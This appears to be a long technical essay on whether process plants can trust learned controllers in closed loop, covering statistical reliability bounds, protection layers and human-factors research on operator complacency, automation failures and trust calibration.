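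Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all of n projects, an observer with no other information should give the next one an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of success. A supplier with eight successes out of eight could therefore claim 90 percent. But a project counts as a success only if its controller met the goal of 10⁻⁷ per hour, and nobody has run the earlier controllers long enough to know whether they did.

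Putting simple, checkable limits around the learned part is more promising. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* suggests that engineers could gain strong prior confidence in a car's machine-learning system by backing it up with simpler safety channels that they can verify. ENEOS constrains its controller with rule-based limits. If engineers can show that no sequence of moves within such limits creates a hazard, their prior confidence no longer depends much on what the model has learned.

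### More hours from fleets and simulators

Running 34 copies of a controller for a year also gives about 300,000 hours. Those hours can be added together if the copies are identical and in similar service. But a learned controller usually learns from data on its own column, so the next plant gets a different model.

Pooling can also hide a bad unit. Suppose that 33 of the controllers never fail and one fails every 10,000 hours on average, which is ten times the permitted rate. The faulty one has a 42 percent chance of getting through the year without failing. If it does, the pooled record would support a claim of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour for all 34 columns, including the one with the faulty controller.

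A simulator running at 1,000 times real speed would produce 300,000 hours of running time in less than two weeks. Butler and Finelli accepted that accelerated testing could work for systems that receive inputs slowly, and a controller that makes a decision every 15 minutes is slow by their standards. But they warned that slower systems usually take longer to test per input, and that someone must also determine whether each output was correct.

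The larger problem is whether the simulator behaves like the plant. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) divides the gap between simulated and real failure estimates into chance variation in the simulated sample, chance variation in the real one, and the simulator's bias. More simulated runs reduce only the first. In the paper's invented example, a car has 17 near-misses in 500 road scenarios and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones. The test requires 95 percent confidence that the two estimates differ by no more than two percentage points, but these results give 83 percent. Doubling the number of simulated runs raises the confidence to 91 percent, and the simulator passes only after being improved.

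That check depends on failures being fairly common. If they are rare, a small sample from the real plant will contain none. A simulator that leaves out their cause will show none either, so the two will agree. For example, a simulator whose transmitters always read correctly would never have produced the false level reading at Texas City, however long it ran.

Recent work on learned controllers uses simulators more modestly, to decide which controllers are fit to try. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) tests each trained controller under sensor noise, delays and drift, concentrating on conditions near the border between safe and unsafe behaviour. A second model, calibrated on 500 other controllers, uses the results to predict whether the controller fails too often. The method then approves the controller, rejects it or abstains, in which case the plant uses conventional control.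 In tests on a simulated paper mill and the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant, 4.4 percent of the controllers it approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6 percent for the best alternative.

A controller counts as "safe" here, in a loose sense, if it fails in no more than 5 percent of scenarios. A paper-mill scenario lasts eight hours, so a controller that barely passed could fail once every 160 hours on average. That rate isn't directly comparable with the limit in IEC 61511, because 30 percent of the scenarios are deliberately stressful and a failure is a poor performance score, not necessarily a hazard. The method's statistical guarantee also holds only for the specified mix of conditions, and only if the new controller comes from the same population as the 500. A plant that trained twenty controllers and submitted the best one would not meet the second requirement.

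A low average failure rate may also be the wrong target. According to *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), process plants typically need to keep temperature, pressure and other variables within limits at every step. Standard reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee this, and the versions that handle limits mostly satisfy them only on average.

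### Claiming less for the controller

A plant doesn't have to prove that its controller's failure rate is as low as 10⁻⁵ per hour if other layers of protection can stop more of its failures from causing accidents. Suppose the plant wants a particular accident to happen no more than once in 10⁷ hours, or about 1,100 years. Dividing the controller's worst credible failure rate by that target rate gives the risk reduction that the other layers must provide. IEC 61511 grades automatic safety functions by how much they reduce risk, from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to SIL 4.

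| Clean running time | Worst credible rate | Risk reduction needed | Level if one safety function provides it all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 840 hours | 1 per 280 hours | About 36,000 times | SIL 4 |
| 35,000 hours | 1 per 11,700 hours | About 860 times | SIL 2 |
| 300,000 hours | 1 per 100,000 hours | 100 times | SIL 1 |

After four years of clean running, the plant could meet its target with a good SIL 2 interlock, but after 840 hours it would need SIL 4, which IEC tells plants to avoid where reasonably practicable. The calculation is also unreliable for the 840-hour case, because the controller might trigger the interlock 31 times a year. HSE treats anything more than once a year as high demand and measures reliability differently in that case.

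This seems the most practical reply, because the plant can test an interlock directly without understanding the model. ENEOS kept its existing alarms and interlocks active, and its manager told the conference that the AI was never the only safety barrier.

The division is valid only if the layers fail independently, so the interlock shouldn't share a transmitter with the controller. *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2* (Derbyshire, 2016) says a plant may claim at most a tenfold risk reduction for a layer of alarms or limits inside the ordinary control system, unless it builds that system to the safety standard. If the control system started the problem, the plant may count only one such layer.

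### Hours that differ from the next ones

The rule of three assumes a constant failure rate, but start-ups are more dangerous than steady running. If 200 of the 35,000 hours were start-ups, the bound for start-ups alone is one failure per 67 hours. The bound from all 35,000 hours is about 175 times lower than the start-up data support. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for machine-learning components whose failures affect safety, estimates a separate failure probability for each kind of situation. A plant could do this with a few categories, such as start-up, feed change and steady running, though each category would have far fewer hours of data.

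Neighbouring hours also tend to resemble each other. Suppose a column receives a new batch of feed each week, and its controller never fails on some batches but fails every eight hours on others. Five weeks without a failure add up to 840 hours but cover only five batches. If 45 percent of all batches were bad, there would still be a 5 percent chance of drawing five good ones in a row. The long-run failure rate could therefore be one per 18 hours, even though the rule of three gives an upper bound of one per 280 hours. Salako and Muhammad's 2025 paper cites earlier work in which even small departures from independence significantly changed the conclusions.

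ENEOS's 840 hours all fell in January and February. Control Global reports that over the following year the controller handled temperature swings of about 40°C and daily changes in feed composition, which is much better evidence than five winter weeks. Still, four years include only about four summers. If a fault appeared only in some summers, four summers without it couldn't rule out, at 95 percent confidence, that it would appear in half of them.

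A plant can reuse some evidence of reliability when the season changes. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has run without failure in winter and will now run in summer. In its example, an assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous, and 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. That ratio depends on the assumptions, so a plant shouldn't simply count old hours at 12 percent. Each additional winter scenario also helps less, because winter driving can't remove the doubt about whether summer is more dangerous.

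### What retraining does to the count

Retraining changes the controller itself. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a bad fix can reduce reliability by any amount, and that apparently the only way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time afterwards. Retraining a model raises the same problem, perhaps more seriously, because it can change the model's behaviour in conditions the engineers weren't trying to improve.

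*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* also covers this case. Suppose the assessor from the earlier table, who began 90 percent confident, has seen the required 75,000 clean hours, and the plant then installs a new version of the controller. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the old hours count in full. If the assessor is 99 percent sure, the plant needs about 2.4 more years of clean running. If the assessor is only 80 percent sure, it needs about 22 more years, compared with 8.6 years for the first version.

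The last result follows from how little the assessor knows, although it looks absurd. The assessor believes only that the new version is probably no worse than the old one, with a one-in-five chance that it is worse. An assessor with independent evidence about the new version, such as checks on its rule-based limits, could do better by starting the assessment again.

If a plant retrains its controller every week and counts only the hours since the last change, it never has more than 168 hours. The bound is then one failure per 56 hours, however many years the controller has been in service. Control Global's article doesn't mention whether ENEOS retrained its model during the four years. A plant that wants its hours to accumulate should freeze the model, record the version with every hour of running, and retrain only when the expected benefit is worth the lost evidence. The second edition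 of IEC 61511 has a similar rule for safety-system devices chosen for their past record. Derbyshire quotes the clause, which requires a revision number for each such device and a new justification of the old evidence after any change.

When a controller has too little running time to support a long-term claim of reliability, the plant can make a claim about a shorter period. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) makes this argument about new aircraft. Flight tests can't show that an aircraft type will operate safely for its whole life, but they may support confidence in the first six months with a small fleet. Experience from those six months is then evidence for the next six. A plant could likewise approve a new model for a month at a time, as long as it is prepared to withdraw approval.

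### Failures that nobody notices

These calculations count only recorded failures. If people record a fraction d of the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 3/(dn). If they record half, the bound is one failure per 140 hours after 840 hours of running, and one per 5,800 hours after four years.

The log also has to record what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied software that decides whether to let a car continue or to intervene, and that can err by intervening needlessly or by failing to intervene when it should. They found that a log which doesn't separate these two errors can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. A plant should likewise record whether the controller cut the furnace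 unnecessarily or failed to cut it when needed.

If nobody intervened, later readings often show whether the controller's decision was right, but after an intervention, a reviewer needs a replay like Waymo's to judge it. Salako and Muhammad assume that reviewers judge correctly, so their bounds don't include the uncertainty from review mistakes.

In a record of takeovers, d depends on how closely operators watch, so it is unlikely to stay constant for four years. If they check less as the clean run gets longer, failures late in the run are the least likely to be logged.

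## Whether people who intervene less still notice failures

It is hard to tell from a plant's records whether operators have stopped checking a controller that rarely fails. Researchers can test this in a simulator by making the automation fail and seeing who notices. Most of these experiments tested students or office workers at a desktop computer for a few hours. A few tested professional operators in realistic control rooms, and those results are harder to interpret.

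### Watching a reliable system while doing other work

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had 24 adults do three jobs at once in a simplified flight simulation. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick and switched pumps to hold two fuel tanks at the right level. The third job was to watch four gauges for abnormal readings, though the computer detected and corrected most malfunctions itself. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice and press the right key.

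Every ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. For one group, the computer's reliability stayed constant, with the computer catching 14 of the 16 in every block for half of the people and 9 for the rest. For the other group, the computer alternated between catching 14 and catching 9.

The groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but they did in the next 11. After the fourth block, people with the varying computer were catching more than 80 percent of its misses, while people with the constant one still caught few. The researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes. The constant group then improved but never matched the other group.

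Participants whose constant computer missed seven malfunctions in every block were not significantly more watchful than those whose constant computer missed two. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people form a view of a machine when they first use it, and that this view becomes harder to change if the machine performs consistently. They expected the same to happen with automation that is 99 to 100 percent reliable, but this is an extrapolation, because their better computer missed one malfunction in eight.

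*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with a total of 40 participants. When people had three jobs to do, those whose computer had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures after about 20 minutes than those whose computer's reliability varied. In a follow-up condition where watching the gauges was the only job, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the computer's reliability varied. This seems to conflict with Bainbridge's claim that nobody can watch a quiet display for much more than half an hour, although these sessions lasted only 30 minutes and the pointers never stopped moving.

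The participants were also partly following instructions. The experimenters had asked them to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, while warning them that the computer was not completely reliable. But a plant gives its operators much the same instruction when it puts one person in charge of several units.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices, that simple practice does not remove it, and that it appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. So it matters what operators do with the time they save. Someone who no longer spends 72 minutes of a shift approving moves may use that time to study how the column is behaving or to run a second column.

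### The first failure is the hardest to notice

In those experiments the computer missed a malfunction at least twice every ten minutes, whereas an operator may supervise an industrial controller for a year before it does anything dangerous. Researchers have known since the 1990s that testing people with such frequent failures is a weakness of the method, because people often miss the first failure they meet and then do better on later ones. An average over many failures therefore overstates how well an operator who meets only one will do.

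An air traffic control simulation published in 2025 avoided this problem by letting the automation fail once for each of 192 participants. One of its two kinds of aid highlighted aircraft that were going to pass too close to each other and left the participant to redirect them. The other redirected them automatically. Some participants had both.

| Aid | What failed | Participants who missed the failure, compared with the first row |
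|---|---|---|
| Automatic redirection only | Redirection | – |
| Both | Redirection only | 8 percentage points fewer |
| Both | Both | 15 points more |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 points more |

People who had both highlighting and redirection also noticed a redirection failure 23.6 seconds sooner than people who had only redirection, as long as the highlighting still worked.

The last row suggests that keeping a person in the loop is not enough to ensure that failures are noticed. These participants made every control decision themselves, yet they missed far more failures than people who only supervised. They had apparently stopped looking for conflicts that the software did not highlight. An operator who approves every setpoint but waits for an alarm before checking the column closely could miss failures for the same reason.

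The second and third rows are the useful comparison for a plant. An alarm with its own instruments can help operators catch a controller's mistakes. If the alarm shares a faulty transmitter with the controller, operators who have learned to rely on it may be worse off than with no alarm.

### More automation, better routine and worse recovery

As a machine does more of the work, performance improves while the machine functions but suffers more when it fails. Human-factors researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues base their case for the effect on their earlier meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation.

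The experiments measured different things, from the time taken to find a fault to steering errors, so the analysts ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and again by result. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. It ranges from −1, when one ranking is the reverse of the other, to 1, when they match completely. Three conditions, for example, make three pairs. If the more automated condition does better in two pairs and worse in one, tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33.

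| Measure | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The averages show the direction of the effect but not its size. The analysts treated any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie, and counted a small but reliable loss the same as a large one. Only five of the nine experiments on failure pointed towards a loss. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments.

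The meta-analysis is best known for its claim that the damage happens when automation goes beyond gathering or analysing information and also selects an action. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the kind that selects an action was associated with better routine performance (tau = 0.68) but worse performance after a failure (tau = −0.90). The proposed explanation is that people stay aware of what is going on when they choose the action themselves.

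If that is right, a plant crosses the line when it adopts advisory mode, because the AI is already selecting the setpoint. Letting it also write the setpoint to the DCS would add less risk than most people assume. But the −0.90 is based on very little data, since only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, with values of −0.82 and −1.

### A process simulation at Idaho National Laboratory

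In *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015) tested something much closer to the choice a plant faces. Their 16 participants were laboratory employees, four of whom had worked as process operators. They ran a simulated chemical plant that heated water, mixed it with a product in two tanks and supplied two customers. Seven levels, temperatures and concentrations had to stay in range.

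Everyone trained for a day and had to run the plant by hand for ten minutes without a safety shutdown before going on. They then came back for four sessions, and in each session they worked for 20 minutes in each of four arrangements:

- **Manual:** the participant set every valve, pump and heater.
- **Intermediate:** when a value was about to leave its range, the software proposed a correction and carried it out if the participant confirmed.
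- **Adaptable:** the participant decided which sections of the plant to hand over to the software.
- **Automatic:** the software ran everything, and the participant watched and could take back any pump or valve.

The intermediate arrangement is a form of human-in-the-loop control, and the automatic one is human-on-the-loop. In each 20-minute period, customers changed their orders twice and a pump went wrong twice. The pump either stopped responding properly to the automation or slowly lost flow without any explicit warning. In every arrangement, the process would leave its range unless the participant intervened. The researchers counted how many seconds of each minute at least one value was out of range.

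| | Minute before an order change | Minute during the change | Minute after the change | Minute after a pump fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.9 | 10.6 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Intermediate | 1.8 | 8.1 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Adaptable | 0.8 | 6.4 | 2.2 | 11.9 |
| Automatic | 0.2 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 16.7 |

The automatic arrangement performed best throughout normal operation but worst after a fault, as the lumberjack effect predicts. Le Blanc and colleagues had hoped that letting people choose what to delegate would provide the benefits of automation without the poorer performance after a fault. It provided most of the benefits, but a good part of the drawback remained.

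The intermediate result doesn't fit the claim about where the damage happens. Participants whose software proposed actions were past the supposed boundary, yet they recovered from faults almost as well as people working by hand. Recovery became much worse when participants no longer had to confirm anything. For a plant already in advisory mode, the next step could therefore be the one that most harms fault recovery.

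This was one small experiment, though, and the report gives averages without significance tests. After a fault, the best participant averaged 2 seconds out of range and the worst averaged 35. Participants were also still learning, since the average across all arrangements fell from 15.1 seconds on the first day to 8.1 on the fourth.

Safety shutdowns followed the same order, rising from 0.06 per fault in the manual and intermediate arrangements to 0.13 in the automatic one. But one person had 23 shutdowns in 29 faults. If the 16 participants each met about 32 faults, that person accounted for nearly half of all the shutdowns, so the difference between arrangements may reflect one person's difficulties more than the effect of automation.

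The experiment is also weak evidence that lost awareness caused the worse recovery. The researchers froze the screen three times in every run and asked participants questions. Participants averaged 5.81 out of 6 in the manual arrangement and 5.73 in the automatic one when asked what had happened in the past three minutes. They did slightly worse in the manual arrangement when asked which values were out of range at that moment, perhaps because more was going wrong. Neither difference seems big enough to explain why recovery was nearly three times worse. The participants may have known that something was wrong but been slow to work out which pump to take over.

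### How rare failures must be for automation to pay

The Idaho figures allow a rough estimate of when automation is better than manual control. Compared with manual control, the automatic arrangement spent 5.9 − 0.2 = 5.7 fewer seconds out of range in each ordinary minute, but 16.7 − 5.8 = 10.9 more seconds in the minute after each fault. If all seconds out of range are equally bad, automation is better whenever there are more than 10.9/5.7 = 1.9 ordinary minutes for each fault.

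Seconds out of range are not equally bad. In an ordinary minute the product is slightly off specification. After a fault the process may be heading for a spill. If a second after a fault costs k times as much as an ordinary one, the break-even interval between faults is

*T = k × (seconds lost per fault) / (seconds saved per ordinary minute)*

The same formula applies to the step from intermediate to automatic. This step saves only 1.6 seconds a minute and loses 9.7 seconds per fault, so faults must be about three times rarer than for the previous step if it is to break even.

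| Cost of a second after a fault, relative to an ordinary one | Break-even interval, manual to automatic | Break-even interval, intermediate to automatic |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 1.9 minutes | 6.1 minutes |
| 1,000 times | 32 hours | 4.2 days |
| 100,000 times | 133 days | 1.2 years |

The 35-day ENEOS run put the upper limit on the failure rate at about one every 12 days. If the Idaho figures applied to that column, the run would be long enough to justify automation at a cost ratio of 1,000 but far too short at 100,000. So a plant can't judge whether failures are rare enough until it estimates the cost of one.

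The Idaho figures almost certainly don't apply to a real distillation column, and the largest error probably makes automation look better than it is. Participants met a pump fault every ten minutes on average, so they were expecting one. If faults came once a year, people would presumably take longer to notice them, and the loss per fault would grow as faults became rarer. If the supervisor noticed nothing for the whole minute, the loss compared with the intermediate arrangement would be 53 seconds instead of 9.7, and at a cost ratio of 1,000 the break-even interval would rise from 4.2 days to 23. The calculation also stops after one minute, while an unnoticed fault on a real column could do damage for hours.

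Other omissions could shift the answer either way. An interlock that stops the process limits the harm from a missed fault, which strengthens the case for automation. Frequent changes of feed or product also strengthen it, because the savings in the Idaho experiment were greater around order changes than in steady running. But the calculation assumes that faults are equally common in every arrangement, and a new controller may introduce new ones. It also treats ten seconds out of range as ten times as bad as one, although an overfull tank may do no harm until it overflows.

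### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Almost none of the participants in these experiments did the job for a living. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the lumberjack effect among licensed nuclear crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole power station, and did not find it. With more automation, crews handled failures no worse, their workload did not change, and their situation awareness improved.

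Eight crews used a computerised procedure system that guided them through their tasks. Each crew worked at all four of its settings, which differed in how much of the work the system did. They began with a routine test of the pressure relief valves, and one valve stuck open. The crew were supposed to notice this and shut a separate block valve. A disturbance elsewhere in the plant and then an automatic reactor shutdown each brought the relief valves into use again, so a crew that had not dealt with the stuck valve would face it twice more.

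Wickens and colleagues object that this study did not test the lumberjack effect, because the failure was in a valve and the procedure system kept working throughout. Software that keeps working while people deal with a fault might well help them more when it does more. In a proper test, the software would have suggested a wrong step or stopped without warning. The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could not have shown a trade-off between performance in routine operation and performance during failures, even if there was one.

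Their second objection is to how the study measured awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. But an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. By the end of the scenario, the crew might also have worked out what they had missed earlier. Jamieson and Skraaning defend the measure as a compromise, because stopping a realistic scenario to quiz the crew interferes with the work. Their defense is fair, but the improvement in awareness is still the weakest of their findings.

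The crews thought that automation made things harder. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a 2018 set of slides by Jamieson and Skraaning, reports that the degree of automation explained 20 percent of the variation in crews' ratings of how far they had been out of the loop and 41 percent in their ratings of how well they had worked with the software. It also explained 30 percent of the variation in the awareness measure, but awareness was better with more automation. Wickens and colleagues think the researchers gave the crews' ratings too little weight. The researchers reply that crews may have just disliked unfamiliar software. Both could be right, because experienced people often maintain their performance by working harder, and they may notice the strain before it affects the results.

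With only eight crews, a real loss could also have gone undetected. To address this, Jamieson and Skraaning added data from two more scenarios in the same series and again found no significant effect on response time or task performance (p = 0.78 and 0.70). They estimated that the larger analysis had a 94 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. This makes a large loss unlikely in that kind of task. It doesn't answer the first objection, because the procedure system worked in all of the scenarios.

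Two other studies in the slides are relevant, one because it used a similar procedure system and the other because its automation came closest to an AI controller in closed loop. In the first, a 2002 experiment at a simulator owned by the French utility EDF, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on handling failures. But most of the participants were engineers working alone, and they did not have to use the automated procedures.

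In a 2009 study at the Halden project in Norway, automation took a simulated reactor from cold start-up to half power, and operators stepped in only when something failed. The researchers searched the data for moments when operators had lost track, and found 17 probable cases against 127 in which they seemed to be following. Experts examined the 17 using video, simulator logs and interviews, and the researchers concluded that, contrary to expectation, the operators had not lost track. This is encouraging for supervised automation, but the study tested only a high degree of automation, so nobody knows how the same crews would have done with less.

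### What counts as a failure

The argument over the stuck valve widened into one about what researchers should mean by an automation failure. If an AI controller ran the Texas City splitter, it could crash and stop sending setpoints, work as designed on a false level reading, or send the right command to a valve that had stuck. An operator would see something different in each case, and only the crash is a failure of the controller in the narrow sense.

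*The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), a later paper by Skraaning and Jamieson, uses three aviation events to argue that defining automation failure too narrowly limits what models of human performance can explain. A well-known example of the problem is Turkish Airlines flight 1951, where automatic systems acted on incorrect sensor information. Experimenters rarely reproduce this kind of failure. A review of 164 studies of driving automation found only two that did.

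This is a gap in the evidence for process plants, where one of the likelier failures is a controller acting on a bad measurement. The people in the 1992 experiment had to catch malfunctions that the computer had missed. A controller acting on a false reading is harder to catch, because its moves still look sensible given what is on the screen.

One critic of the nuclear study conceded that a stuck valve is representative of many real failures but raised two other objections. The first was that crews met a stuck valve in every scenario, so after the first they were hardly surprised. The second was that crews had no competing task, and complacency usually appears when people have one. Jamieson and Skraaning call the second objection plainly wrong, since crews had to deal with several developing problems at once. In reply to the first, they say that performance varied a great deal throughout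 and that some crews could not solve the scenario at all. That shows the task was hard, but crews may still have been looking for a stuck valve by the third or fourth time.

The critic also cited a list of 26 aviation accidents and incidents involving automation, 58 percent of which involved pilots who were out of the loop or had poor situation awareness. This is good evidence that trained professionals can lose track of what automation is doing. But the list leaves out the flights on which automation prevented an accident, so it can't show how often professionals lose track or whether they would have done better with less automation.

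Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, doubts that researchers need to agree on a classification. Labels also affect who gets the blame. Investigators look at the software if a problem is called an automation failure and at the operator if it is called a human performance problem, and they may overlook the organisation that never tested the two together. But Chiou thinks a list of failure types could help people test a system before using it. A plant could use such a list to check that its simulator exercises include false readings and stuck valves as well as a controller that switches itself off.

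### Rail signallers

Professionals outside the nuclear industry have taken part in a few experiments too. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, in *Impact of Automation*, studied six signallers from a large London signal box, each with at least five years' experience there. The signallers used a realistic simulator at three levels of automation that British railways already use. At the lowest level, they set every train's route themselves. At the middle level, trains followed preset paths unless the signaller cancelled them. At the highest, software chose routes from the timetable and resolved conflicts between trains. After 15 minutes of normal running, the researchers closed a platform at a busy station, and the signallers had to send trains around it for another 15 minutes.

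The simulator scored them on how well trains kept to the timetable. They averaged 75 percent at the lowest level, 82 at the middle and 85 at the highest, where scores also varied least. Most of the gain came from the simpler automation.

With the most automation, they also spent an average of 365 seconds of each 15-minute period sitting back and watching the screens, compared with 22 seconds when they set routes by hand. Balfe and colleagues call this passive monitoring. The figure shows that people intervened less and relaxed more, but they may still have been following the trains closely. The researchers didn't measure situation awareness, so we can't tell from this figure whether people noticed less.

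Closing the platform raised workload at every level of automation. The rise was sharpest at the highest level, from 1.8 to 3.7 on a nine-point scale, but this was still below the 4.4 for signallers setting routes by hand before the closure. The result favours automation when a disruption is obvious. However, the researchers announced the closure, so nobody had to discover it. An operator who gets a phone call about a tripped pump is in a similar position, but one whose level transmitter has drifted has to notice the fault without being told.

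### What a plant can take from the dispute

The two sides have mostly tested different things. The laboratory experiments show that people with other work to do often miss failures of automation that has been behaving consistently, and the Idaho results suggest that removing the need to confirm each action slows recovery. The nuclear studies give some reason to think trained crews can supervise a good deal of automation and still handle equipment faults, at least while their supporting software works. Wickens and colleagues themselves call it an open question whether the lumberjack effect applies to complex systems in real use.

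None of these experiments gave trained process operators a closed-loop controller that went wrong without warning and compared them with similar operators who approved each move. A plant that expects its operators to catch that kind of failure is relying on an ability nobody has shown. The evidence is better for plants that need operators only to respond to faults an independent alarm has already signaled.

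A plant can't easily test this in its own training simulator, because it can surprise each crew only once. In the earlier risk example, a fall in p from 0.9 to 0.7 was enough to cancel the benefit of fewer operator errors. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall that large at the usual 5 percent significance level, with one surprise failure per crew, a plant would need about 62 crews approving each move and another 62 supervising. Measuring how quickly crews respond, instead of only whether they do, would reduce the number, but few sites have even a dozen crews. Companies that run similar controllers at several plants could pool their results if every crew faced the same failure and none had heard about it beforehand.

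## Whether operators' trust matches the controller's reliability

How carefully operators check a controller depends partly on how much they trust it. Operators who trust it too much let its mistakes through, while those who trust it too little override good moves or switch it off. Before a plant stops asking operators to approve moves, its managers need to know which of these operators are doing, and asking them how much they trust the controller isn't enough.

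### Two ways for trust to be wrong

Most researchers use the definitions of trust and reliance from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004). Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the automation will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, such as leaving the controller in automatic or accepting its setpoint. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it, so an operator may trust a controller and still run the unit by hand because there is no time to set it up.

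Operators can trust automation too much or too little. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew didn't step in when its automatic navigation failed. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Operators at some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

Trust can also be about right on average but fail to vary with conditions. Lee and See describe trust as having poor resolution when a large change in the automation's capability produces only a small change in trust, and poor specificity when people don't distinguish between the automation's functions or between situations. Suppose a controller makes one bad move in 1,000 during steady running and one in 20 during start-up. An operator who always expects one in 1,000 will be well calibrated for nearly the whole year, but will trust the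 controller far too much during the few hours of start-up.

### Trust in a simulated milk plant

Much of the research on trust in process control uses a simulated plant that pasteurises milk. A pump sends raw milk through a heater. Milk between 70 and 85°C goes to the output vat, cooler milk goes back through the heater, and hotter milk burns and is wasted. The participant can set the pump's flow by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. The experimenter can make the pump or its display malfunction.

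*Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports two experiments with this plant. Any sign of incompetence in the automation lowered trust, even one that had no effect on overall performance. Distrust of one function of a component spread to its other function, but not to independent equipment. Participants used automation they trusted and otherwise preferred to do the job themselves. The more they trusted the automation, the less they monitored it.

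John Lee, of Lee and See, reported four more experiments in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), some of which he also published with Moray. A fault affected trust over several trials. According to Lee and See, trust didn't recover fully even after the automation became reliable again. They also note that a small, unpredictable fault could reduce trust more than a large, constant one, because people learned to work around the constant one.

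Lee and See report that a first-order differential equation describes these changes. In simplified form, if the controller's reliability suddenly changes, the share of the adjustment that trust has made after time t is

*1 − e^(−t/τ)*

where τ, the time constant, is larger for people who adjust more slowly. Suppose an operator has a time constant of three days and learns only from watching the controller. If reliability drops when a 12-hour start-up begins, the operator's trust will have moved only 15 percent of the way to the right level by the time the start-up ends. Someone therefore has to tell operators beforehand where the controller is weak.

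In these experiments, people tended to choose manual control when their self-confidence exceeded their trust in the controller, and automatic control when their trust was greater. A statistical model based on trust, self-confidence and each person's general bias explained between 60.9 and 86.5 percent of the variation in how much participants used three automatic controllers. Self-confidence can also be misplaced. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that copied their behaviour and performed equally well.

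If operators lose manual skill, as Bainbridge predicted, they may also lose confidence in their own control of the plant and intervene less often, even if the controller hasn't improved.

John Lee's fourth experiment also found that people monitored automation more often when they didn't trust it. This can cause both too much trust and too little to persist. Operators who trust the controller too much check it less, so they see fewer of its mistakes and have less reason to lower their trust. Operators who distrust it and switch it off can't see it working well. Shadow running would let sceptical operators see how the controller performs, but it wouldn't help those who have stopped checking it.

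### Attempts to repeat the experiments

Muir and Moray also studied what trust is based on at each stage. Participants rated the pump's predictability (whether they could tell what it would do from moment to moment), its dependability (whether they could count on it to do its job) and their faith that it would cope with future situations. Muir had expected trust to rest first on predictability, then on dependability and finally on faith. Muir and Moray found the reverse order, a result that many later papers cited.

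Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the simulator in Japan and tested 12 students, three of whom were excluded from the analysis after crashing the plant. Dependability was the best predictor of trust at every stage. Lee and colleagues published the replication in 2021. *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (Long, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments in which trust rested first on dependability and later on predictability and faith. These results are good reason to drop the original sequence, but the two teams overlap and the samples are small, so there is not much reason to adopt a new one.

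FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one replication of the 1996 paper and records it as failed. For a plant, whether trust predicts what operators do matters much more than the order in which trust develops, so a single verdict on the whole paper is too broad.

Muir and Moray originally reported a high correlation between trust and use of the automation, but Jieun Lee found weaker ones. In her first experiment the correlation was 0.31, so trust accounted for about a tenth of the variation in use. In a later experiment with engineering students it was 0.09, which was not statistically significant.

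One reason may be that many participants chose a mode and stayed with it, so their behavior can't show whether trust affects the choice. In the first experiment, three of the nine people in the analysis used only manual control and three used only automatic. In the later experiment, the average and spread for the fault-free plant imply that three of the ten left the pump in automatic throughout and seven never used automatic control for it.

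Her first group also kept the pump in automatic about 64 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent in the original study. She suggests that people are now more used to automation, or that the task was so hard that the participants doubted themselves.

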